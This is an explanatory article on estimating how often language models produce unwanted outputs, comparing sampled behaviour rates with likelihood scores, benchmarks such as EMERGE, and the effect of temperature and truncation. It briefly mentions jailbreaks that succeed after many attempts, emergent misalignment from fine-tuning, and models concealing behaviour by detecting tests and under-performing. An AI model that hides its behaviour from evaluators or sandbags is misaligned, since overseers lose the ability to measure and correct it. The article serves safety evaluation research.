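# Using the probability a language model gives to unwanted text to measure its propensities

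## How language models assign probabilities to text, and what a propensity is

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given any preceding text. Chatbots and AI agents write by repeatedly using those probabilities to choose the next piece. Developers and outside evaluators want to know how often a model will do something unwanted, such as deceiving its user or assisting a crime. They usually run the model many times and count the bad outputs. They can also write out an unwanted answer and compute its probability under the model, even if no test has ever produced it. Both methods use the same distribution over text, but they can lead to very different conclusions about the same model, and much recent research concerns when one can substitute for the other.

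### From logits to the probability of a string

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a function that takes the text so far and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The last layer of the network gives each token a raw score, the logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

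Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, because e to any power is positive. So before any decoding rule cuts off unlikely tokens, every model gives every string some probability, including unwanted strings. We therefore learn nothing new from finding that an unwanted answer has a non-zero probability, but we might learn something from how large that probability is.

To write, the software picks one token, appends it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and carries on until it picks a special end marker or reaches a length limit. The text that follows the prompt is the continuation. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. Take an invented case. The prompt reads: "You made a mistake that cost a client money, and the client asks what happened. What do you do?" Suppose the model gives "I"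 a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "would" 0.2 after "I", and "lie" 0.01 after "I would". The probability that the answer opens with "I would lie" is then

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. Researchers mostly work with logarithms, because sums are easier to handle than products of very small numbers. The log-probability of the string is the sum over its tokens, here −0.69 − 1.61 − 4.61 = −6.91. Length matters a great deal to these figures. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and there need be nothing odd about the answer.

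Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so each prompt has only one answer. Temperature and other decoding settings change the probabilities before the draw, so a measured rate of misbehavior holds only for the settings used.

### The probability of a behaviour

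Evaluators usually care whether an answer is deceptive or dangerous, not how it is worded, so they use a judge that takes an output and returns yes or no. Nazeri and colleagues allow the judge to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, but in current practice it is usually another language model. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter judge, which flags borderline answers, raises the measured rate of harm without any change in the model.

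With a judge in place, one can define the quantity that both methods are after. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability: the probability that one output sampled for a fixed prompt shows the behaviour. Any single output is a yes or a no, but the elicitation probability is continuous, so it can separate two prompts that have both produced nothing but refusals. Written out, it is a sum over complete continuations:

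elicitation probability = sum of P(continuation | prompt) over all continuations that the judge labels as the behaviour.

In the invented case, suppose the behaviour is any answer that endorses deceiving the client. The model gives "I would lie" a probability of 0.001, but that includes answers like "I would lie awake all night and then tell them everything". Say these answers account for 0.0004 and real endorsements of lying for the other 0.0006. Endorsements in other wordings ("I'd blame the software", "Say nothing and hope") add 0.0014, so the elicitation probability is 0.002. The score for the three supplied tokens included some answers that don't endorse deception and missed most of the probability of those that do.

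Nobody can compute the whole sum for a real model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. There are two practical ways to estimate the sum.

An evaluator can measure a propensity in two ways. The first is to sample many outputs, run the judge on each and report the share it flags. This share, the behaviour rate, estimates the elicitation probability directly. The second is to supply a piece of text and compute a likelihood score from the probabilities the model assigns to it, without sampling. Jones and colleagues used both methods and describe the trade-off. Scoring one specific harmful output takes a single pass through the network, but the score may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful harmful help in some other form. Repeated sampling comes closer to what they wanted to measure but takes far more computation.

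Reading the probabilities of specific answers gives a lower bound on the elicitation probability. The elicitation probability is the sum of the probabilities of all complete answers the judge would flag, so the total for any subset of them can't exceed it. Nazeri and colleagues extend this bound to unfinished answers by requiring that once an opening counts as harmful, every continuation of it does too. This rule works better for a slur than for an opening like "I would lie", because the words that follow can change what "I would lie" means.

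### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 answers to one prompt and the judge flags none of them, giving a behaviour rate of zero. If the true elicitation probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which stays above 5% for every p up to about 0.003. At the usual 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only rates above roughly 0.3%. Over a million queries of the same kind, a rate of 0.3% means 3,000 bad answers. The model in the invented case, with its elicitation probability of 0.002, would have no answers flagged in a test of 1,000 samples about one time in seven.

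A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate at about 3/n after n trials with no events. The two-sided interval that Nazeri and colleagues use gives a somewhat higher limit, 0.37%, for the same set of trials. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the caution about such results to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no complications in a group of patients does not show that the risk is zero.

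Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary of the same work, gives the example of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in the real world. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers unsafe outputs with a probability of around one in a million, when the sampling budget allows perhaps ten outputs per prompt. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about three million clean outputs to lower the upper limit on that probability to one in a million.

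Counting can still be useful. Kaur asks how much a clean result should change anyone's opinion, which depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. If a 1% harm rate is unacceptable, requiring clean results on 299 prompts keeps the chance of passing a model with that rate below 5%. But a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set of harmful requests, barely helps to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. It is 0.77 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower one. These calculations also assume that trials are independent and that the test queries resemble those the model will receive in use. The second assumption is often less likely to hold.

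A likelihood score can measure probabilities too small to estimate by counting sampled outputs. This is its main advantage, since computing a probability of one in a billion takes no more work than computing a probability of one half. The score is exact, but it covers only the text the evaluator supplies.

### Propensity

An elicitation probability applies to one prompt, under one judge and one set of decoding settings, whereas a propensity is a model's tendency to behave in some way across a stated range of circumstances. The term is fairly new in this field. In early 2024, *thinking about propensity evaluations*, a work-in-progress forum post, described the phrase "propensity evaluations" as about eight months old. The European Union has since adopted the idea in its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose models and treats propensities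 as a source of risk separate from capabilities. Its examples range from discriminatory bias to harmful resistance when someone tries to change a model's goals.

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally describe a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. The 2024 post quotes an example from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, was capable of writing harmful text, as jailbreaks showed, but had a propensity not to, since it usually refused requests for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction when it defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

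Propensity and capability are harder to separate in a test than in theory. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, includes one propensity test, which measures honesty by checking for outputs that contradict the model's own stored knowledge. This restriction is necessary because a false answer from a model that lacks the fact is a failure of capability, not honesty.

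A single output is weak evidence of a propensity, though it can be strong evidence of a capability. If a model produces a working piece of malicious code once and the evaluator can reproduce the result, the model is able to write it. Kaur observes that no number of clean outputs is equally strong evidence that a model lacks the ability. But one output is weak evidence of how often the model behaves that way. If one answer in 1,000 samples is bad, the 95% confidence interval for the rate, calculated as Nazeri and colleagues do, runs from about one in 40,000 to one in 180.

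A large sample is also not enough to establish a propensity if it all comes from one sort of situation. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object to reporting a propensity as one overall rate, because the rate shifts with the mix of situations in the benchmark. In their deliberately trivial example, a system that likes red must choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to produce the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will. A benchmark full of pairs like the first would make a mild bias look severe. They instead estimate the strength of the tendency from the pattern of choices across many such items, and the estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Their work still relies on observed choices,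 but it shows why a claim about propensity has to specify the circumstances it covers.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that models predicted their own behaviour poorly when asked about it. They tested 12 model configurations on nine behavioural evaluations. In the one on sycophancy, for instance, they measured how often a model dropped a correct answer in each subject when the user pushed back, and asked the model to predict those rates. Across all the evaluations, the correlation between self-description and behaviour was +0.04, where 1 would be perfect and 0 is no relation. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to +0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave +0.28, so the models' answers mostly did not reflect anything specific to the particular model. Questions about the model itself also produced lower estimates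 of harmful behaviour than the same questions about a generic agent.

This applies to likelihood scores too. The invented prompt about the client is a question about what the model would do, so 0.002 is the probability that the model says it would be dishonest. Reading that number from the logits does not make it the probability that the model would deceive a client.

Researchers often call a propensity "latent" when tests have not shown it, but tests can miss a propensity for different reasons. The behaviour may be rare, with a small probability on the prompts the evaluator used. It may be untriggered, meaning absent on those prompts but common on others that nobody tried. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher quoted in the 2024 post, was referring to this case when he described evaluations that test under what circumstances a model would actually try to do something. Or the model may conceal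 the behaviour by detecting the test and behaving differently there. The European code counts detecting an evaluation and under-performing on it as a form of deception. In psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits, "latent" has a milder meaning. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use it to mean only that one infers a propensity from behaviour and cannot observe it directly, as with a person's ability at arithmetic.

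## Ways of scoring an unwanted answer

Researchers use at least six likelihood scores, and the same refusal to the same prompts can score 0.3 on one and 0.0002 on another. The scores refer to different events, and some aren't the probability of any event. In the formulas below, x is the prompt, y is an answer the evaluator supplies, and y₁ to y_T are its T tokens.

### Teacher forcing

A language model computes next-token probabilities for every position in a text at once, so an evaluator can score a supplied answer with one run of the network (a forward pass). Generating a 60-token answer takes about 60 runs, one after another, because each new token has to be added to the text before the next can be predicted. To score an answer, the evaluator appends it to the prompt, runs the network once and reads off the probability of each answer token given the text before it. Researchers call this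 teacher forcing. The name comes from training, where the network also predicts each token from the correct preceding text rather than from its own guesses.

Scoring a single answer takes about as much arithmetic as sampling one, but it is faster because the model processes the tokens in parallel. Scoring reduces computation most by needing only one pass, whereas estimating a behaviour rate may need thousands of sampled answers. It also needs no judge, because the evaluator has already decided that the text is bad.

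Scoring several short answers to one prompt takes even less compute, because the software can store its intermediate results for the prompt and reuse them. In *Prefix Probing*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured the extra time needed to score a handful of short phrases with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Reusing the stored results cut that time from 0.246 seconds to 0.015.

A bigger obstacle than cost is that evaluators need the probability of any token they choose, which commercial interfaces often don't provide. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran into this when choosing judges for a benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rejected requests for log-probabilities, and several GPT-5 models returned them for at most the five most probable tokens, where the previous generation had returned twenty. The tokens of an unwanted answer will often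 be outside the top five. People therefore mostly score whole answers with open-weight models, though developers can also do it with their own.

### The probability of an answer letter

In a forced choice, the prompt lists the answers and asks for a letter. The invented question about the client might offer "A: Admit the mistake" and "B: Blame the software". The score is P(B | x), the probability that the next token is B. Researchers often report the logit margin instead:

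logit margin = z_B − z_A = log P(B | x) − log P(A | x),

where z is a letter's logit. The two expressions are equal because softmax divides both exponentials by the same total, which cancels. If the logits are 5 for A and 3 for B, the margin is −2, and B gets 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%, of the probability that the two letters share. The margin is handy near the extremes. A fall in P(B) from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 is hard to see on a scale from 0 to 1, but it moves the margin by 2.3.

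The margin ignores every token except the two letters. A model that gives B a probability of 0.02 and A 0.01 has a positive margin, although 97% of the time it would write something else, perhaps "I" or "Neither". It is worth checking the two letters' total probability as well. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) found that listing the options in the prompt and adding even one worked example raised this total, but for some models these steps left accuracy unchanged or reduced it.

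A forced choice removes the problem of wording, because all the ways of blaming the software fall under B. But it also puts the idea of blaming the software into the prompt, and the model might never have come up with that idea itself. P(B | x) is the probability that the model chooses that option from a list.

### The probability of an opening phrase

Many answers declare themselves in the first few words, so an evaluator can score only those words:

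P(opening | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_k | x, y₁ … y_{k−1}),

where k is the length of the opening. This is the probability that the output starts with exactly these tokens. The exactness can be a nuisance. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the probability of "I can't" as a stand-in for refusal by a small Llama model, and had to add up two token sequences because the apostrophe can be straight or curly.

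A model can refuse without using a particular phrase, so the phrase's probability is an imperfect measure of refusal even when the phrase is common. In a set of 11,000 labelled answers, "I can't" accounted for about 88% of refusals, but its log-probability had an AUROC of only 0.764. This is the chance that the log-probability is higher for a randomly chosen prompt the model refused than for a randomly chosen one it answered, and random guessing would give 0.5. A compliant opening can also mislead, since a model may begin with "Sure" and then decline.

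Yang and colleagues built a detector of harmful prompts, called Prefix Probing, on the same idea. They take a set of refusing openings and a set of agreeing ones, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't provide help on that" and "Of course, let's work through this step by step". For each opening they average the log-probability over its tokens, and they then average over the openings in each set. The score is

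s(x) = average for refusing openings − average for agreeing openings,

and the detector flags the prompt if s(x) is above a chosen threshold. Across five datasets, the version that used Qwen2.5-72B had a mean F1 score of 86.1, where F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The best of nine dedicated safety classifiers scored 85.6.

The choice of phrases mattered a lot for some models. With hand-written openings, the AUROC for Qwen3-8B was 0.299, worse than chance. It rose to 0.840 with openings that an automatic search picked for that model. For Qwen2.5-72B, the search made almost no difference (0.912 and 0.915). One likely explanation for Qwen3-8B's low score is that, as a reasoning model, it normally starts with a chain of thought, and neither hand-written opening is a natural first sentence for it.

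These results are good for a detector, but a detector only has to rank prompts. If the probability of every refusing phrase is, say, a thousand times too low, choosing the threshold to match corrects for the error. Someone estimating how often a model complies can't ignore that factor.

### The probability of a keyword after a supplied prefix

An evaluator can also write the first part of the answer and score only the word on which its meaning turns:

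P(w | x, c),

where c is the supplied beginning, or prefix, and w is the keyword. In the invented case, c could be "I would tell the client that the", with "software" as the unwanted next word and "mistake" as the acceptable one. Suppose "software" has a probability of 0.2. That is the probability of the word given that the model has already written the prefix. If the prefix itself has a probability of 0.001, the model would produce the whole phrase unaided with a probability of only 0.0002.

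The prefix can largely determine the score. After "I would make sure the client never finds out that the", almost any fluent model will continue with something incriminating, because the evaluator has already written the deceptive part. A neutral prefix that the model might well have written itself gives a much more informative score.

Jones and colleagues used the probabilities of both keywords and full fixed outputs to forecast rare behaviour. The keyword scores were higher and took equally little compute. But using them to measure misuse means assuming that an attacker can write the start of the model's answer, which only some interfaces allow.

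### The probability of a whole answer

The log-probability of a full fixed answer is

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(y_T | x, y₁ … y_{T−1}).

If the sum includes the special token that ends the answer, it measures how likely the output is to be exactly y. Without that token, it measures how likely the output is to start with y, whatever follows. This includes outputs that go on to reject y, for example by adding "but of course that would be wrong".

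The exact string matters when the misbehaviour is reproducing memorized text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested whether models could reproduce books from their training data. They prompted each model with 50 tokens of a book and computed the probability of the next 50. For a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, one Llama model gave a probability of about 35%, so a user who tried repeatedly could expect the exact passage about once in three attempts. If only an exact copy counts, the likelihood score and the elicitation probability are the same quantity.

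Memorised text is unusual because nearly every token has a probability close to 1. Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token passage as extractable if its total probability is at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean of about 0.87 per token.

Ordinary answers are much less predictable. Take a 60-token answer that explains how to blame the software, with tokens that average 0.6 (a geometric mean, which is the right kind of average for a product). Its probability is

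0.6⁶⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁴,

or about 5 in 100 trillion. Nobody would ever see that string by sampling. Yet the same model might blame the software in 1% of its answers. It would take about 200 billion equally probable wordings to make up the 1%, which sounds absurd until one counts the choices. Thirty-eight independent places where either of two words would do ("client" or "customer", "problem" or "error") are enough to produce more than 200 billion versions. Spread over 60 tokens, that is an average of about one and a half options per token.

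The lower bound that one string gives on the elicitation probability can be too low by a factor of 200 billion. The size of this gap also varies between answers, because a freely worded explanation has many more alternative wordings than a stock phrase. A low score may therefore only mean that the idea can be expressed in many ways.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this problem its name. In one of its examples, a multiple-choice question asks what a man should use to submerge himself in water, and the right option is "Whirlpool bath". A language model gives much more probability to "Bathtub", which isn't an option, and this leaves less for "Whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3 correctly favors "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gives "Canada" the higher probability when the right option is written as "U.S. of A."

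They proposed dividing by a baseline:

corrected score = P(y | x) ÷ P(y | x₀),

where x₀ is a neutral prompt such as "the answer is:". An odd phrase is improbable after both prompts, so its oddness should cancel. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on one common-sense test from 61.0% to 66.7%, but on another it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%. Wiegreffe and colleagues later found that such corrections could be useless or harmful for some models. The ratio is not a probability in any case. It measures how much the question raises the chance of the answer, which is helpful for picking between options but doesn't give a rate.

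A more direct approach is to add up the probabilities of many wordings. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), gives an example from another *Gatsby* passage. The exact continuation has a probability of 0.143, and two nearly identical continuations have probabilities of 0.148 and 0.067, so the probability of getting a near-copy is at least 0.358. Three wordings are easy to score, but no single-pass shortcut exists for scoring all the near-copies. For a 50-token passage and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion strings differ from the original by at most two substituted tokens.

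Their solution is a beam search, which extends a small number of promising partial answers one token at a time and keeps only the most probable at each step. The total probability of the near-copies it finds is a lower bound on the risk. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, whereas reliably estimating a 0.1% risk by plain sampling can take around 100,000. The method works because most of the probability of a memorised passage is in a few very similar strings. I expect it to do much less well on an intention like blaming the software, where the 1% is spread over billions of different answers.

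### Averaging per token

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes the penalty for length:

average log-probability = (1/T) × log P(y | x).

Raising e to the average log-probability per token gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This is 0.6 for the 60-token answer above, and would also be 0.6 for a six-token answer with equally predictable tokens. But the probability of the six-token answer is about 5%, a trillion times that of the longer one. An evaluator therefore can't work out how often either answer appears from the average alone. The average is not the probability of any event, and adding the averages of several wordings does not give a meaningful total.

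Averaging over tokens can also raise an answer's score when predictable words are added to it. In the invented case, "I would lie" has a probability of 0.001 and a per-token mean of 0.1. Adding "to the client about what happened", six words with a probability of 0.8 each, necessarily lowers the probability of the string, to 0.00026, but raises the per-token mean to 0.4.

Whether averaging improves a comparison depends on the task. In the GPT-3 results that Holtzman and colleagues report, averaging raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on a test of choosing the best ending to a passage, and lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on a set of easy science questions.

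*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) shows how far the scores can diverge on one piece of text. It scores the seven-token refusal "I can't fulfill that request." on 658 harmless prompts, each in its original form and in a form reworded to make that refusal more probable. These are the mean log-probabilities, without the end token:

| Score | Original prompts | Reworded prompts | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
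| First token ("I") | −11.6 | −1.4 | 10.2 |
| Opening phrase ("I can't") | −22.3 | −5.9 | 16.4 |
| Full refusal | −24.5 | −8.4 | 16.1 |
| Average per token | −3.5 | −1.2 | 2.3 |

Converted back from logarithms, the scores for the reworded prompts are about 0.25 for the first token, 0.003 for the opening phrase, 0.0002 for the full refusal and 0.30 per token. A phrase-matching detector found no refusals in the responses to those prompts, so reading the 0.30 as a refusal rate would be badly wrong. Reading the 0.25 that way would be no better, because many helpful answers also start with "I". Nearly all of the difference between the two sets of prompts comes from the opening phrase. Once the model has written "I can't", the rest of the sentence is about as probable in one set as in the other.

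### The paired margin

A single score rises and falls for many reasons that have nothing to do with the behaviour. A paired margin tries to remove them by comparing an unwanted answer with an acceptable answer to the same prompt:

paired margin = log P(y_bad | x) − log P(y_good | x).

The margin is the log-probability of the unwanted answer minus that of the acceptable one. If both answers are one token long, this equals the logit margin. For answers of any length, e raised to the power of the margin is how many times more probable the unwanted answer is than the acceptable one. A margin of zero means the two are equally probable, whether each has a probability of 0.4 or one in a quadrillion. Researchers often average each log-probability over the answer's tokens before subtracting, and the margin then generally no longer gives this ratio if either answer is longer than one token.

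Anything that changes both log-probabilities by the same amount cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If both answers discuss the client and the invoice in the same formal tone, the difficulty of predicting that topic and tone mostly drops out. So does the effect of some general damage to the model. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, removed three quarters of the layers of an ordinary model, and its log-probability for a sentence agreeing to a harmful request fell from −2.8 to −13.2. The damaged model could no longer solve any of the maths problems in their test, and the fall did not mean it had become more careful.

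The margin between two reference answers also reflects differences unrelated to the propensity being measured. Length is one, unless the evaluator averages over tokens. Authorship is harder to correct for, because models usually give higher probabilities to text that resembles their own output. Suppose a related model wrote the acceptable answers and people wrote the unwanted ones. If style alone makes the tokens average a probability of 0.7 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, the averaged margin starts at −0.34, and the margin summed over 60 tokens starts at −20, however honest the model is. Comparing the same pair across two versions of a model removes a fixed bias of this kind, so changes in a margin are easier to interpret than its level. But if training moved the model towards one author's style, the change will include that too.

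In their main experiment, Azizi and colleagues studied models that run the same block of weights several times, in loops, and tested what happens when an operator runs fewer loops to save money. For each harmful prompt, they compared the probabilities of a fixed refusal and a sentence that begins to comply. In one model, the share of harmful prompts on which the complying sentence was more probable rose from 0.405 at full depth to 0.770 with a single loop. On harmless prompts, the share barely changed, from 0.760 to 0.780, which suggests that the model had lost something specific to harmful requests and had not just become more agreeable.

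The 0.405 is far too high as an estimate of how often the model complies. In answers generated at full depth, the model gave real help with only 0.038 of harmful requests. The gap is probably partly due to wording, since the model can refuse in many ways and the margin counts only one of them. Changes in the margin don't always match changes in compliance either. In a larger model of the same family, running one loop had no effect on the margin, but harmful compliance in the generated answers rose from 0.035 to 0.344.

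### The modes of the EMERGE benchmark

EMERGE, the 2026 benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, puts several of these scores in one package. It measures emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on narrow harmful data. It has four evaluation modes:

- Free-form: the model writes an answer and judges score it.
- A/B choice: the software compares the probabilities of two answer letters, after shuffling the order of the options and the letters independently.
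- Sequence: it compares the average log-probabilities of a complete misaligned answer and a complete aligned one, which is a paired margin averaged per token.
- Pivotal token: it supplies a partial answer and compares the first tokens of a misaligned and an aligned way to go on.

In the three modes that use probabilities, EMERGE counts a misaligned preference whenever the misaligned option has the higher score. This makes the results easy to report but discards the size of the difference between the scores. If a model gives the misaligned letter a probability of 0.4 and the aligned letter 0.6 on every question, its rate of misaligned preferences is zero, although it would choose the misaligned letter in 40% of samples.

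The paper reports only free-form results. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and sampled ten answers per question from a bank of 3,202 questions, excluding those that overlapped with the training topic. Two judges scored the answers. The other three modes would have needed much less compute on any question with a suitable pair of answers, but the paper has no data on whether they would have ranked the models in the same order.

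## How decoding settings change the probability that matters

A language model computes one set of logits at each step, but the software that runs it can turn those logits into many different output distributions. A likelihood score normally uses the probabilities at temperature 1 over the whole vocabulary. If the deployed product uses other settings, the score describes a different distribution from the one the product samples from. The error for a single token can be fiftyfold, and some strings with fairly high scores can never appear in the product's output.

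### Temperature

Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax:

P_T(i) = exp(z_i / T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where z_i is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the vocabulary. At T = 1 this gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and log-probabilities are by definition the logarithms of these, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, which moves probability towards the leading tokens. A temperature above 1 narrows them.

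In the forced choice about the client, suppose the letter for blaming the software has a logit 4 lower than the letter for admitting the mistake. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the odds of the unwanted answer at temperature T are e^(−4/T).

| Setting | Probability of the unwanted answer | Expected number in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 1.8% | 180 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.33% | 33 |
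| Temperature 0.5 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator who reads 1.8% from the logits and applies it to a product running at temperature 0.5 overestimates the rate by a factor of more than 50. Underestimating the rate is worse. An evaluator who tests with greedy decoding reports a rate of zero for a product that, at temperature 1, will blame the software 180 times in 10,000.

Lowering the temperature makes an unwanted answer less likely only if another answer is more probable. With two possible answers and a logit margin of +1 in favor of the unwanted one, its probability rises from 73% at temperature 1 to 88% at 0.5 and 100% under greedy decoding. Because greedy decoding picks the most probable answer, a greedy test over many prompts measures the share of prompts on which that answer is bad. Like EMERGE's counts of misaligned preferences, this share doesn't measure how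 close the good and bad answers were in probability.

The conversion is this easy only because a forced choice has one step and two candidates. For a longer answer, an evaluator can't divide the log-probability or the paired margin by T, because the denominator in the formula depends on every other token at every step. For example, a token with a probability of 0.5 at temperature 1 stays at 0.5 at any temperature if one other token has the remaining half. If that half is split evenly among 500 tokens, the first token's probability rises to 0.998 at temperature 0.5. Its log-probability at temperature 1 is the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs the full set of logits at each position.

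### Top-k, top-p and exact zeros

Top-k and top-p remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Both use the formula

P′(i) = P(i) ÷ Σ_{j in K} P(j) if token i is in K, and 0 otherwise,

where K is the set of tokens that the software keeps. Under top-k, K holds the k most probable tokens. Under top-p, K is the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, top-k with k = 2 and top-p with p = 0.9 both remove the third token and leave 0.73 and 0.27. Greedy decoding is top-k with k = 1.

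In the forced choice with a margin of −4, the acceptable answer has a probability of 98.2%. A top-p of 0.99 keeps the unwanted answer, and a top-p of 0.98 removes it. Users don't always know which top-p is in use. A contributor to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, wrote that the interface had earlier rejected any top-p except 0.98 for models in the GPT-5 series. If the software applies temperature before top-p, a temperature of 0.7 raises the acceptable answer's probability to 99.7%, and a top-p of 0.99 then removes the unwanted answer too.

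Cooper and colleagues included the decoding settings when they scored whole passages to measure how well models had memorised books. They used teacher forcing, but at each position they applied the settings (temperature 1 and the top 40 tokens in their main experiments) and renormalised before taking the log-probability of the book's next token. The sum of these values is the passage's log-probability under those settings. If any of the passage's 50 tokens falls outside the top 40, the passage has a probability of exactly zero, however likely the other 49 are.

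Truncation raises the probability of a passage that survives it, because renormalising divides each token's probability by the total probability of the tokens the software kept. If that total averages 0.95 over 50 tokens, the passage becomes 13 times as probable. If the passage then has probability q per attempt, a user at those settings needs log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − q) attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. That comes to seven attempts for the *Gatsby* quotation at 35%, and 2,995 for a passage at the 0.1% threshold.

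Cooper and colleagues also checked their code on 10,000 passages from a collection of Enron emails, using the small model Pythia 1B. Greedy decoding reproduced 0.74% of the passages, but 5.52% had a probability above zero under sampling. A greedy test would have missed most of the passages the model could reproduce, though many of those may have had a very small chance of being generated.

Truncation removes strings that contain an improbable token, but it can leave improbable strings made of likely tokens. The invented answer "I would lie" had token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01. If the tokens more probable than "lie" add up to 0.95, a top-p of 0.95 makes the answer impossible. The 60-token explanation of how to blame the software has a probability of 5 in 100 trillion, but it may well survive because its low probability comes from its length rather than from any improbable token. An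 evaluator therefore can't assume that truncation eliminates a rare behaviour, since it may remove the blunt wordings and leave the roundabout ones.

### Refusals that change from run to run

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how often a model's response to a harmful request changes with the temperature or the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. Larsen put 876 requests from two public test sets to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), for a total of 70,080 answers. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

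For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared the label of a single run with the majority label of all five seeds at the same temperature. The two labels agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. These figures somewhat overstate reliability, because the single run is also one of the five votes. The temperature formula predicts this decline for requests on which refusing and complying are close. With a margin of −1, the unwanted answer has a probability of 3% at temperature 0.3 and 27% at 1.0.

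Much of the instability was on requests where it isn't obvious what the model should do. For 89% of the requests involving copyrighted text, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were that unstable. Compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, so more variation did not mean more harm on average. Larsen suggests that some answers at that temperature may have been too incoherent to count as help.

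Five seeds are enough to show that a model's answers vary, but far too few to detect rare answers. For each prompt with at least one compliant answer, Larsen estimated how many attempts it would take to get one. The median was two, meaning the typical prompt in this group had produced compliance in half of its runs, so the experiment mostly found common failures that a single run can miss.

### Answers that greedy decoding hides

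Research on unlearning has gone further with repeated sampling. Unlearning is extra training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private facts or copyrighted text, and its developers have mostly tested it with greedy decoding. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, instead drew 200 answers to each question and asked how much the most revealing of k answers would give away. When a judge marks each answer simply as leaking or not, their estimate for one question is

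leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where n is the number of answers drawn, c is the number that leak, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n contain no leak. With many samples, the estimate approaches 1 − (1 − q)^k, where q is the probability that one answer leaks. Applied to the forced choice with a margin of −4, the chance of at least one unwanted answer in 128 is 90% at temperature 1, 34% at 0.7 and 4% at 0.5.

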